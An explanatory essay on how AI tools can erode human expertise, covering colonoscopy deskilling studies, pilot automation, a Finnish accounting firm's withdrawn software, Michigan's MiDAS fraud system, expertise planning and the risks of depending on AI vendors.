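In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marks suspected growths on the screen during the examination. As part of a larger trial, it switched on automatically on some dates and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out each centre's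 first 100 examinations after the introduction to give doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

| Examinations without AI | Before AI arrived (795) | After AI arrived (648) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas found per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas found per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
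| Cancer found | 0.8% | 1.2% |

The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. It was the only one of the four measures to change statistically significantly. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower than before.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations on days when the AI was on, compared with 22.4 percent on days without it and 28.4 percent before the AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may therefore have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because doctors in the comparison group may have become worse by using AI at other times. Zhou (2025) responds in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, that this depends on whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group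 had used AI before.

Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors may have become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without the AI. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they had AI to help them. This explanation is more about attention, and it seems more likely than forgetting, since three months is a short time in which to forget a skill built over decades. An institution would need a different remedy for each problem, because more training won't help a doctor who still knows what an adenoma looks like but has stopped searching for it carefully.

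### Objections to the Polish study

The patients examined after the AI was introduced differed from those examined before. More of them were men, who tend to have more adenomas, but they were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. The researchers adjusted for both but could not adjust for differences that nobody recorded. In more than a third of cases, they did not know why the patient was examined.

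Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, during the study, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 diagnostic examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The patients from the waiting lists may have been less likely to have adenomas, which would have lowered the detection rate even if the doctors were as skilled as before.

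The doctors may also have worked faster. They search mostly while withdrawing the camera, so a quicker withdrawal gives them less time to look. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal times, which Zhou considers an important gap. If the doctors hurried because they had more patients, the results would look the same as if AI had made them careless.

The study also included only 19 doctors, and the fall in their detection rate was very uneven. Among the five women, the rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent. Among the 14 men, it dropped from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, which could be due to chance. The women performed about a quarter of the examinations but accounted for roughly two thirds of the overall fall. The two centres with the highest initial rates also fell the most. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good period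 to be followed by a more ordinary one. Still, the rate fell at all four centres.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find it hard to reconcile a real loss of skill with the lack of a significant decline in adenomas per examination or in advanced adenomas. The objection is strong for advanced adenomas, which doctors found just as often as before. It is weaker for adenomas per examination, because these fell by about 20 percent, almost the same proportion as the detection rate, and the decline narrowly missed statistical significance. The doctors may have overlooked less conspicuous growths while still finding the more dangerous ones.

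Zhou adds that the detection rate was low throughout, at 25.7 percent across both periods, against a US target of 35 percent. The result may therefore not apply to doctors who start from a higher rate. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* classes the finding as a "signal", its term for a result that rests on a single study or on a design open to confounding. That seems about right, because the fall in detection is real but the study can't establish that AI caused it.

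### Colonoscopy studies since then

The most direct follow-up is *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers withdrew it. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. This measure is quicker to obtain than the adenoma detection rate because it doesn't require a laboratory result, but it has been tested less thoroughly.

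| Examinations with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Neither group's results after the AI was gone differed significantly from its results before it had AI. The margin of error for the experienced doctors is consistent with a small loss, but not with one as large as in Poland. Three of the six experienced doctors got better and three got worse.

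Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree because they measured doctors' unaided work at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The harm may therefore be temporary, which would fit the idea that AI affects attention more than knowledge.

A Japanese study makes that explanation less convincing. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. Like the Polish doctors, its doctors worked both with and without AI, but their detection rate without AI did not decline. Doctors who had detected many adenomas before the hospital had AI kept improving, and the others stayed about the same. The study covered 4,712 patients and, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi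 Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors. It was not randomized, and an editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

In both of the reassuring studies, a loss caused by AI could also have been hidden by the improvement that doctors normally make with two or three years of experience. This problem is greatest for the less experienced Norwegian doctors, some of whom also performed very few examinations in the last phase. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have relied on it too little to lose much skill.

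There is some evidence that doctors can learn well with AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared the later independent work of doctors trained with AI and doctors trained without it. The AI-trained doctors had a detection rate 5.3 percentage points higher and took 0.8 minutes longer to withdraw the endoscope. The slower withdrawal may be a good habit that they learned from the AI. But the study included only six doctors, so both differences may come from the individual doctors rather than their training.

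### What pilots forget and what they keep

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have with AI. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment on how prolonged use of automation affects the ability to fly by hand. Sixteen pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator under three levels of automation. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the researchers recorded how often the pilots made a significant error in speed, altitude or course.

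Pilots needed different skills at each level of automation. With only the autopilot off, they steered by hand but followed a computer's instructions on where to go. With those instructions off as well, they had to work out what to do from the instruments. With everything off, they also had to keep track in their heads of where the aircraft was and where it should go next. Casner told Inside Science that this last task was "flat-out intellectual work" and that it produced the more worrying problems.

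Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that pilots had kept their ability to control the aircraft and scan the instruments reasonably well, but had more trouble with tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Margondai and colleagues also include diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next among the skills that suffer. So the pilots had more difficulty combining the instrument readings into an understanding of the flight than reading the instruments.

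The experiment compared levels of automation and did not test the same pilots before and after years of automated flying, so some of the errors may show only that navigating without a map is hard for anyone. Casner and colleagues also concluded that pilots may keep their thinking skills if they stay actively engaged while the automation is flying. For example, a pilot who predicts the next turn before the computer makes it is still practising navigation.

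Few skills in a lending or claims department resemble hand control. An officer who returns to unaided work after three years will remember how to open a file and read a bank statement, but she may struggle to combine 20 facts to judge whether someone will repay. This comparison is between very different jobs, so it can only suggest what an institution should test. A test of whether staff can still operate the old software would miss the skill most likely to have faded.

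### Radiotherapy planners and problem-solvers

The radiotherapy study followed 42 people: 15 radiation oncologists, 12 physicists, seven dosimetrists and eight administrators. Over a year, Ehsan and colleagues held 24 interviews and five workshops and watched staff at work in 52 sessions. The AI made planning 15 percent faster and slightly improved the plans. But by the ninth month, at least three of the dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand.

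Nearly all the evidence of lost skill is self-reported. The exception was an informal workshop exercise in which a couple of staff members made a plan without AI and took longer than they once had, but that is too few people to measure a decline. Staff also discussed their fears together in the workshops, so some may have picked up from colleagues the idea that their intuition was "rusting". Partway through the year, the researchers added a feature that showed who had made each decision and why, which may have changed how people used the AI.

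The study is more useful as a record of how habits change. The researchers saw the dosimetrist prepare fewer alternatives, a change that the hospital's figures on speed and quality did not capture. Staff remained more alert in unusual cases. One senior oncologist ignored the AI's plan for a patient with unusual anatomy, but some less experienced colleagues trusted the AI even in complex cases.

Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) provide much weaker evidence in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*. They surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. The share who used AI daily rose from 52.4 to 95.7 percent. Participants also attempted four mathematical problems of increasing difficulty, and the share of correct answers fell from 95.2 percent on the easiest to 47.8 percent on the hardest.

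That drop is between easy and hard problems, not between earlier and later surveys, so it isn't evidence that anyone lost a skill. The participants were volunteers from one campus, some of them joined or left between surveys, there was no comparison group without AI, and the researchers ran no statistical tests. The most relevant result is that on the hardest problem, participants' confidence in their answers exceeded their accuracy by 34.6 percentage points. If staff are similarly overconfident on difficult cases, an institution can't rely on them to know when they need help.

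Research on older tools gives some reason to doubt that a new tool always weakens its users' skills. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. But those students still had lessons in which a teacher made them practise, unlike a loan officer whose job has become checking scores. Margondai and colleagues also note that generative AI can take over the reasoning itself, whereas a calculator takes over only the arithmetic. They treat this as a reason AI's effect on skills might differ, not as proof that it does.

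### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Mori told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". The remedies proposed for individuals are based mainly on reasoning about how people learn and on evidence about related problems.

The easiest remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. The loan officer would again have to produce her own figure for every file. In experiments, thinking first reduced over-reliance, but those experiments do not show that it preserves skill over months or years. *Augmentation or erosion?* recommends that doctors form their own hypotheses before consulting AI, but presents the benefit as a proposed relationship that nobody has measured. Budzyń and colleagues list such techniques among the remedies that future studies should examine.

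If writing down a provisional decision adds five minutes to each of the bank's 60 referred files, it takes five hours a day, or two thirds of one officer's time. The method also doesn't suit every job. A colonoscopy system marks growths while the doctor is still searching, so the doctor can't be asked for an opinion first.

The benchmark people compare their answers with also matters. One physicist in the radiotherapy study ran a weekly bet in which colleagues guessed what the AI would produce before they ran it, and the closest guess won a free coffee. The game makes people think, but it rewards them for predicting the AI, including its mistakes. For a trainee, that could lead to mis-skilling. It would be better to compare a lender's guess with what later happened to the loan, or a physicist's guess with a plan that experienced colleagues had agreed on.

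### Regular work without the AI

Another radiotherapy physicist made at least one plan a week without AI, as a way of "sharpening the blade". Nobody measured whether it worked. The practice takes little extra time if the department needs the plan anyway. Someone who makes one of ten weekly plans by hand gives up about a tenth of the time that the AI saves. Suppose each of the bank's four officers also decides two ordinary applications a day without ever seeing the score. At half an hour per application, that takes four hours a day in total, or about half of one officer's time.

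The colonoscopy studies suggest that unaided work may not be enough to maintain skill. After the AI arrived, the Polish doctors still did 47 percent of their examinations without it, far more practice than one plan a week. If AI caused their decline, that practice did not prevent it. The Japanese doctors also split their time between rooms with and without AI, but their skills did not decline, so the number of unaided cases can't be the only thing that matters. Feedback may matter too, since a doctor who misses an adenoma usually never finds out.

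Practising without AI can also harm patients. In the Norwegian trial, less experienced doctors found a polyp in about eight more patients per 100 when they used AI. If they practise without it, some patients may go home with a polyp that the AI would have caught. The AI made no measurable difference for experienced doctors, so their practising without it would probably do patients little harm. Unaided practice is riskiest among the doctors who most need to learn. A hospital can reduce the risk by having an experienced doctor watch, or by running the AI out of the trainee's sight and checking its marks before the examination ends.

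### Simulators and recency rules

Practice on simulated cases avoids that risk. A bank could give its officers old applications without the scores, have them decide, and immediately show them whether the borrower repaid. Twenty files a quarter would take each officer ten hours, or about 2 percent of her working time. The bank could include cases that the model got badly wrong, which are too rare in daily work for anyone to learn from. It would have to leave out most refused applicants because they have no repayment record.

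The flight experiment suggests that such exercises should withhold all of the AI's help. Switching off only the autopilot would have tested mainly the skills that pilots had kept, because their difficulties appeared when they had to navigate for themselves. Similarly, an officer who practises without the score but still sees the model's list of main reasons practises only part of the judgement. Simulation is less useful against lapses of attention, because people concentrate when they know they are taking part in an exercise. If the Polish doctors' problem was carelessness on ordinary days, a simulator might not have revealed it.

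A recency requirement lets people do a task alone only if they have done it recently. Airline pilots, for example, must generally have made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days before they can carry passengers. Such a rule is easy to check, but it doesn't show how well the person did the task. Counting landings is also a poor measure of the thinking skills that caused Casner's pilots more trouble. A bank that wanted a similar rule could count the complete files each officer had decided without the score, and require anyone who had decided too few to practice on old cases.

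All these remedies take time the AI was supposed to save, and individuals rarely control that time. Some of the radiotherapy staff kept practising on their own initiative, but most did not. When a physicist argued in a workshop for dedicated time to plan by hand, an administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster."

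## How an organisation loses expertise and what it should keep

A bank could lose the ability to lend without its model even if every loan officer kept their skills, because officers retire and change jobs, and managers have little reason to replace them once a model does most of the work. An accounting firm that stopped using reliable software was still relearning the work two years later. Michigan's unemployment agency had a different problem after it automated accusations of fraud. Putting people back in charge took new training, a new law and far more staff time than the agency had.

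### What leaves with an expert

Some of what an experienced loan officer knows is not written in any manual. She may know that a local employer pays half its wages as a spring bonus, or that one kind of payslip is easy to forge. New officers used to learn such things by working near her on easy files. If the model decides the easy files, the bank no longer needs juniors to handle them, and in ten years it will have few people ready for the hard ones.

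An organisation can also forget the reasons for its rules. Suppose the bank refuses loans to anyone who changed jobs in the past three months, because criminals once used fake employment contracts to borrow money. After the officer who wrote the rule retires, her successors may keep applying it to honest applicants long after the fraud has stopped, or drop it and let the fraud return.

Frimpong argues that categories and cut-offs introduced with an AI system may survive as informal "best practices" after an organisation withdraws the system. Officers who learned from the model to distrust gaps in income might keep refusing applicants who have them, even though nobody can say whether the rule was ever sound.

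### Forty reviewers with and without hiring

The number of experts in an institution is a stock, like water in a tank. Newly trained people flow in and leavers flow out:

experts next year = experts this year − leavers + newly trained

If a bank has 40 expert reviewers and 10 percent leave each year, it needs four replacements a year to keep that number. If it replaces no one, it will have about 24 left after five years (40 × 0.9⁵).

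| Years since the bank stopped training replacements | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reviewers left | 40 | 36 | 32 | 29 | 26 | 24 |

The decline doesn't look like a crisis in any single year, but if a replacement takes three years to train, managers have to act long before they run short. A bank that needs at least 24 reviewers must start training people at the end of the second year, when it still has 32 and the model is probably working well. A bank that needs 30 could never have stopped training replacements, because it would fall below that number in less than three years.

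To gain four new reviewers a year, the organisation also needs 12 trainees at any time, and more if some drop out. Cutting these positions is an obvious way to save money for a manager who has just bought a model.

Rebuilding expertise takes longer than losing it, because experts have to teach the newcomers. Suppose half of the reviewers can each take one trainee for three years. With 24 reviewers remaining, the bank can start 12 trainees. By the time they finish, seven of the 24 have left, so the total is 29. After another three years it is about 35. Even if no trainee drops out, the bank needs nine years to pass 40, almost twice as long as the five-year freeze that caused the loss.

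The bank could hire experienced reviewers from competitors, but only if the competitors had kept training them. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers who leave have average expertise. The most experienced reviewers retire first, so the remaining 24 may know less than 60 percent of what the original 40 knew.

### What hiring figures can reveal

A fall in junior hiring is an early warning of lost expertise, because the number of experts falls only years later. The 2026 research reviewed by Margondai and colleagues offers little direct evidence on junior hiring. They argue that people should move from producing answers to specifying and checking them, and describe this shift as "barely visible" in labour-market data. Ehsan and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI threatens college graduates five times as much as high-school graduates, but a measure of the threat to jobs doesn't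 show how many junior underwriters or claims handlers employers have stopped hiring.

A fall in junior hiring may have causes other than AI. High interest rates can reduce hiring at a bank whether or not it uses AI, so a fair comparison would include jobs at similar firms that AI hardly affects. Hiring fewer juniors also need not mean having fewer experts later. If the bank used to hire ten trainees to end up with four reviewers, and now gets four from five trainees, its future supply of reviewers is unchanged.

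Steady hiring can also hide a loss of expertise. A bank may take on as many juniors as before but have them spend three years accepting the AI's scores, which could leave them unable to decide a case themselves. The number of people who learn each year to decide a complete file alone is a more useful figure than the number hired. Banks can count this themselves, though national statistics don't include it.

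### The accounting firm that withdrew its software

The accountants mentioned earlier, who had forgotten routine tasks after more than a decade of automation, worked for a Finnish firm with almost 1,000 employees. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first described the case, and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) returned to it with further interviews. The later paper puts the period of use at seven years, from 2008 to 2015, and is probably more reliable because it rests on a more detailed history.

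The software handled depreciation, the yearly loss in value of clients' buildings, machines and vehicles. Finnish accounting and tax rules can give different figures for the same asset, and unless someone tracks the difference, it grows from year to year and becomes hard to trace. The accountants entered the price and the depreciation method, and the software did the rest, including completing the tax form. They could have checked how it worked, because a help function explained the logic of each step, but they rarely opened it because the results were always right.

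The firm had seen some risk in this. It appointed one "key user", an accountant who attended outside courses and taught the others about rule changes. The others did not have to attend the courses, and nobody tested what they knew. One recalled that she often stopped listening in the internal sessions because the software would handle the changes anyway.

In 2015 senior managers replaced the software with a general accounting system, because they wanted the whole company on one platform. Neither they nor the accountants realised how much of the work the old software did, and the accountants could not give a full list of the functions they would need. The project team left out the function that allocated the depreciation differences, mistaking it for a "luxury feature". The key user disliked the decision and soon left the firm.

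Some months later, the tax agency and clients began asking about balance sheets that did not match. Nobody had allocated the differences, because nobody knew they had to. The firm had to call in consultants from the old software's vendor to trace the missing amounts, and clients asked how they could trust the firm's figures.

The accountants relearned the work by looking up old client files in a copy of the software that still ran offline and rebuilding its calculations in Excel. They studied tax law, worked through difficult cases together and wrote manuals. The firm also made outside training compulsory. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving. Another institution might not have a surviving copy of the system, a vendor willing to help, or a few people who had done the work before 2008, as this firm did.

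The firm lost its expertise in three ways. An accountant with 15 years at the firm had grown unsure of work she once knew. Two colleagues who joined at about the time the firm adopted the software had never learned the finer points. The key user's knowledge had not faded, but the firm lost it when that person resigned.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the decline in skill with two vicious circles. Individuals practise less and rely more on the software, while managers see good results and stop enforcing the training that would maintain skills. The evidence is 25 interviews with 16 people, most of whom described events from memory, and nobody had tested the accountants before the software arrived. The balance-sheet errors are harder to attribute to interviewees' poor memory.

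Because skill is hard to measure, the researchers suggest watching what people do. Managers can ask whether staff know which steps the system performs, whether they keep up with changes in the rules, and whether they check results before sending them out. The accountants had largely stopped doing all three long before 2015.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency shows how an organisation can keep people who know better and still make decisions without using what they know. After the 2008 financial crisis, the agency owed the federal government 3.8 billion dollars, and the state's auditor found that it might have missed millions in overpayments. The agency hired private vendors to build MiDAS, a system to find and pursue fraud (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

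MiDAS went live in October 2013. It was a set of fixed "logic trees", not AI in the modern sense, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*. When an employer's wage records didn't match a claim, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant didn't answer within 10 or 14 days, the system recorded deliberate fraud, demanded repayment with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could then seize tax refunds. It could not assess whether the claimant had intended to mislead the agency, though that intent separates fraud from a mistake.

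One woman missed a questionnaire that the agency had posted to her online account. The agency demanded that she repay 7,095 dollars in benefits and pay a penalty of 28,380 dollars. An employee had opened her case, but staff who decided fraud cases used the same logic trees as the software, so they would have reached the same result.

The state also laid off many of the agency's staff as it automated their work. A consultancy had advised the state to let MiDAS recommend decisions and have examiners review them. It also urged the agency to end its employees' reluctance to make fraud findings, which the employees considered too harsh on claimants. Some of that reluctance may have been excessive, but it may also have reflected years of seeing people fill in forms incorrectly. A former director, who was a lawyer, testified that he had advised against the fraud logic trees and that his advice was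 not followed, though as a defendant in the case he had reason to say so.

A later state review found that 93 percent of the fraud findings it examined were wrong. The review covered 22,427 automated cases, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, but Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) puts the total number of flagged cases at 53,633, so the 93 percent error rate was not measured across all of them. Estimates of the number of people wrongly accused range from more than 34,000 (Charette, *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*) to about 40,000 (Carr).

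The agency's director switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015 after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. Some employees evidently still had a sense of how much fraud was plausible, but the automatic findings went on for nearly two years before their doubts led to a change.

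Restoring human review took much more than turning off a feature. The agency assigned trained staff to investigate every fraud case and contact the claimant or employer when they needed more information. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) quotes the agency as saying it had introduced systematic training. Under a court settlement, the state suspended collection and re-examined old findings. Legislators banned fraud findings based only on computer-identified discrepancies. In January 2024, a court approved a further 20 million dollars for about 3,000 claimants.

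The agency still lacked the capacity to review a surge of cases. When claims soared in 2020, the system flagged 540,000 of 1.7 million for possible fraud, and Bridge Michigan reported that this froze payments for weeks or months. If an examiner needed half an hour for each flagged claim, reviewing them all would take about 160 people a full year. The agency's director later blamed its failures during the pandemic on staffing shortages, frequent changes of leadership and a faulty computer system, according to WCMU's *House lawmakers hear from state unemployment agency over 5th pandemic-related audit* (2024).

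The Michigan case is weaker evidence of forgotten skills than the accounting firm case, because the agency's worst mistake was to adopt a bad rule and apply it without investigation. But putting an employee back in the process would not have restored judgement if that employee still had to apply the same logic trees.

### When a skill should lapse

Many skills aren't worth keeping. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give the example of changing gear by hand, which few drivers with automatic gearboxes need to practise. They add that keeping up obsolete skills uses time people could spend learning useful ones.

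Some research on other technologies is also reassuring. Margondai and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. This is evidence against the idea that technology dulls the mind in general. But people with healthier minds may also find technology easier to use, and the Finnish accountants would have needed specific knowledge to allocate depreciation, however good their general cognition was.

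The case for letting a skill lapse is stronger when the AI does the job better than people and training is expensive. If the bank's 12 trainees cost 50,000 euros each, it spends 600,000 euros a year to maintain its supply of reviewers. Suppose it expects to need them in an emergency once in 20 years, and that they would prevent a loss of 5 million euros each time. They are then worth 250,000 euros a year, which is less than their training costs, so the bank should let the skill go. It should keep them if the loss prevented would be 20 million, because they would then be worth a million a year. The figure of once in 20 years is a guess, because few institutions have used AI long enough to know how often they will need reviewers in an emergency.

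This argument gives a good reason to use a superior tool, but it can leave out the risk that the tool will become unavailable. The accounting firm's software did the work very well for years, and the firm then withdrew it for reasons unrelated to quality. The accountants remained legally responsible for the tax reports throughout.

A bank must also keep checking that the AI is still better. This doesn't always require the skill that the AI replaced. An analyst who can't assess a loan can still compare predicted defaults with actual ones, but will struggle to explain why the model has started to fail for one group of borrowers, or to judge a case too new to have an outcome.

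### Which expertise to keep

An institution can decide by asking four questions about each skill. How much harm would follow if the AI failed and nobody had the skill? How long would it take to rebuild? Could the institution get it from outside in time? Do staff need it to check the AI? For the lending bank, the answers might be:

| Skill | Harm if missing | Time to rebuild | Available outside | Needed to check the AI | Decision |
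|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working out repayments by hand | Small | Days | Widely | No, a spreadsheet will do | Let it lapse |
| Deciding ordinary small loans | Large if lending stops | About a year | At lenders that still train people | Yes, for sampled cases | Keep a core group |
| Judging self-employed applicants' income | Moderate | Three years or more | Rarely | Yes | Keep several experts |
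| Knowing why lending rules exist | Large but slow to appear | Perhaps impossible | No | Yes | Keep written reasons and people who understand them |

The time needed to rebuild a skill matters mainly when compared with how long the service can wait. The accounting firm needed about two years to make clear progress, but its clients' tax reports were due every year, so it should have kept the skill. If a bank can close a small product for six months without much harm, it can let the skill behind that product lapse if relearning it takes four months.

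Outside help can shorten the wait, but it is least dependable when many institutions need it at once. If ten banks lose the same vendor's model on the same day, they will all call the same few consultants.

The question about checking should matter most. If staff need a skill to tell whether the AI is right, the AI's good record is a poor reason to abandon the skill, because without it the institution may not notice when the AI becomes less reliable. The institution can safely drop the skill only if it has another way to check the AI, such as reliable outcome data that arrive soon enough to act on.

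An organisation can keep a skill without keeping all 40 reviewers, but it needs more than one expert. If 10 percent leave each year, a lone expert has a 41 percent chance of leaving within five years. The chance that three experts will all leave in that time is only about 7 percent if they decide independently, but the same event may drive several people out. The accounting firm's key user left because of the same decision that made that person's knowledge essential. The firm later changed how its teams worked so that accountants would ask each other first and go to the team leader only as a last resort.

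## How dependence on a vendor limits control and exit

The Finnish accounting firm could call in its old vendor's consultants, and it still had a copy of the software that ran offline. An institution that uses an AI model over the internet has no copy of it and can lose access overnight. In February 2026 the US president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. Some civilian agencies cut off their staff's access the same day. The Pentagon had six months to stop using the models and took more than seven.

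### The companies behind one summary

Suppose the bank buys software that summarises a loan applicant's documents for the officer. The software company sends each page to a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other companies build products on. The model runs in a cloud company's data centre, on specialised chips that another company designed. The bank has a contract only with the software company.

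| Layer | What the bank can't see | What it can't change | What replacing it involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Who gets them in a shortage | Supply and price | Nothing the bank can do itself, and few companies make them |
| Cloud | Which of its other suppliers use the same data centre | Faults and repair times | Moving data and software, often over months |
| Foundation model | The training data, and sometimes which version answered | The weights, the requests it refuses, the retirement date | Minutes to connect another model, weeks or months to test it |
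| Application | The instructions it adds to each document | The choice of model | New connections to the bank's records, and retraining staff |
| AI feature added to existing software | Sometimes that it exists | When it arrives | Giving up the whole product |

The last layer is AI that vendors add to software the bank already uses, which is the easiest to miss because the bank never decided to buy it. A vendor may add a feature that drafts refusal letters to a program officers have used for ten years, and nobody at the bank will have tested the feature or entered it in the bank's inventory. The FSB draft describes large international banks that check vendors' release notes for AI features the banks have not approved. This works only if the vendor mentions the feature and someone at the bank reads the notes.

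The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) describes global technology companies that offer both AI models and the infrastructure to run them, which gives these companies a high degree of control over computing power, data storage and access to models. Other trends could reduce this control, including new suppliers of cheaper models that anyone can download and more competition in hardware.

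Figures on supplier concentration are scarce. In a 2024 survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, outside suppliers provided a third of all AI uses, up from 17 percent two years earlier. The three most commonly named suppliers accounted for 73 percent of mentions for cloud services and 44 percent for models. These percentages count mentions, so they don't show how many firms would have to stop lending if a supplier failed. Few supervisors could work that out, since only a few of the financial authorities surveyed by the Financial Stability Board in early 2025 were asking firms how critical their AI applications were. The board found that firms still seemed to make little use of generative AI in critical functions, though they were exploring new uses.

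### How the bank can lose control

A vendor can change how a model behaves without warning its customers. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent. Responding to an early version of the paper, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a change in a model's behaviour is not the same as a loss of ability. Their point about the model is fair, but a change in behaviour could still stop a bank's tested instructions from working.

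Many vendors let business customers stay on a fixed version, which solves the problem until the vendor retires that version. If the vendor retires each version a year after release and a bank's validators need four months to test a new one, the bank can use each tested version for at most eight months. Its validators also spend a third of every year testing replacements for versions that still work.

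Outages come without notice. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI's services, including ChatGPT and the connection through which other companies' software uses its models, failed or ran badly for more than four hours. According to OpenAI, its engineers had installed a monitoring tool that overloaded the system controlling its servers, and the overload then kept them from getting into that system to remove the tool. Customers could only wait or use something else. If the bank receives its 2,000 daily applications evenly around the clock, about 360 would have arrived during the outage.

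The software company can also exploit this dependence more slowly, by raising its price. Suppose it charges 50 cents per application, or 365,000 euros a year. Switching to a rival that charges the same would cost the bank 900,000 euros in testing, training and new connections. Over a three-year contract, the company can raise its price by up to 300,000 euros a year, or about 80 percent, before leaving becomes cheaper. Reducing the cost of switching limits how much the company can charge, so preparing to leave can save the bank money even if it stays.

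A bank can also give up control at the start by accepting the vendor's own tests as proof that the product works. A vendor's software may read 98 percent of payslips correctly, but that figure doesn't show how well it reads the photographs of handwritten invoices that many of the bank's applicants, who are self-employed couriers, send instead. Vendors often publish a model card, a document describing a model's data, uses and known limits. The FSB draft cautions that these cards are generally not written for finance and may not explain how to fit the model safely into a bank's systems. In the UK survey, 46 percent of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because outsiders had built it.

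### The US government's exit from Claude

Anthropic's Claude models were deeply embedded in American defence work by early 2026. Until shortly before Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

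| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | The president orders all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gives the Pentagon and similar users six months |
| 5 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer gives its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products |
| 27 August | A federal court in California rules that the government acted unlawfully |
| 10 September | A Pentagon official says that about 90 percent of the move is complete |
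| 25 September | A federal appeals court in Washington upholds a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk |
| Early October | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's tools |

Civilian agencies had almost no time to prepare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the government's personnel office blocked Claude on the day of the president's order. The health department announced it would disable Claude, and on 2 March it told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". An institution with an exit plan would already have done that work. Reuters' *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026) reports that the health department directed its staff to ChatGPT and Gemini.

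The State Department replaced the model behind its internal chatbot within days, but the chatbot lost about a year of recent data. According to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026), its data ran to June 2025 with Claude but only to May 2024 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Uptime figures would not have shown this loss, because the chatbot kept running. Employees who had built their own set-ups on Claude had until 6 March, a week after the order, to move them.

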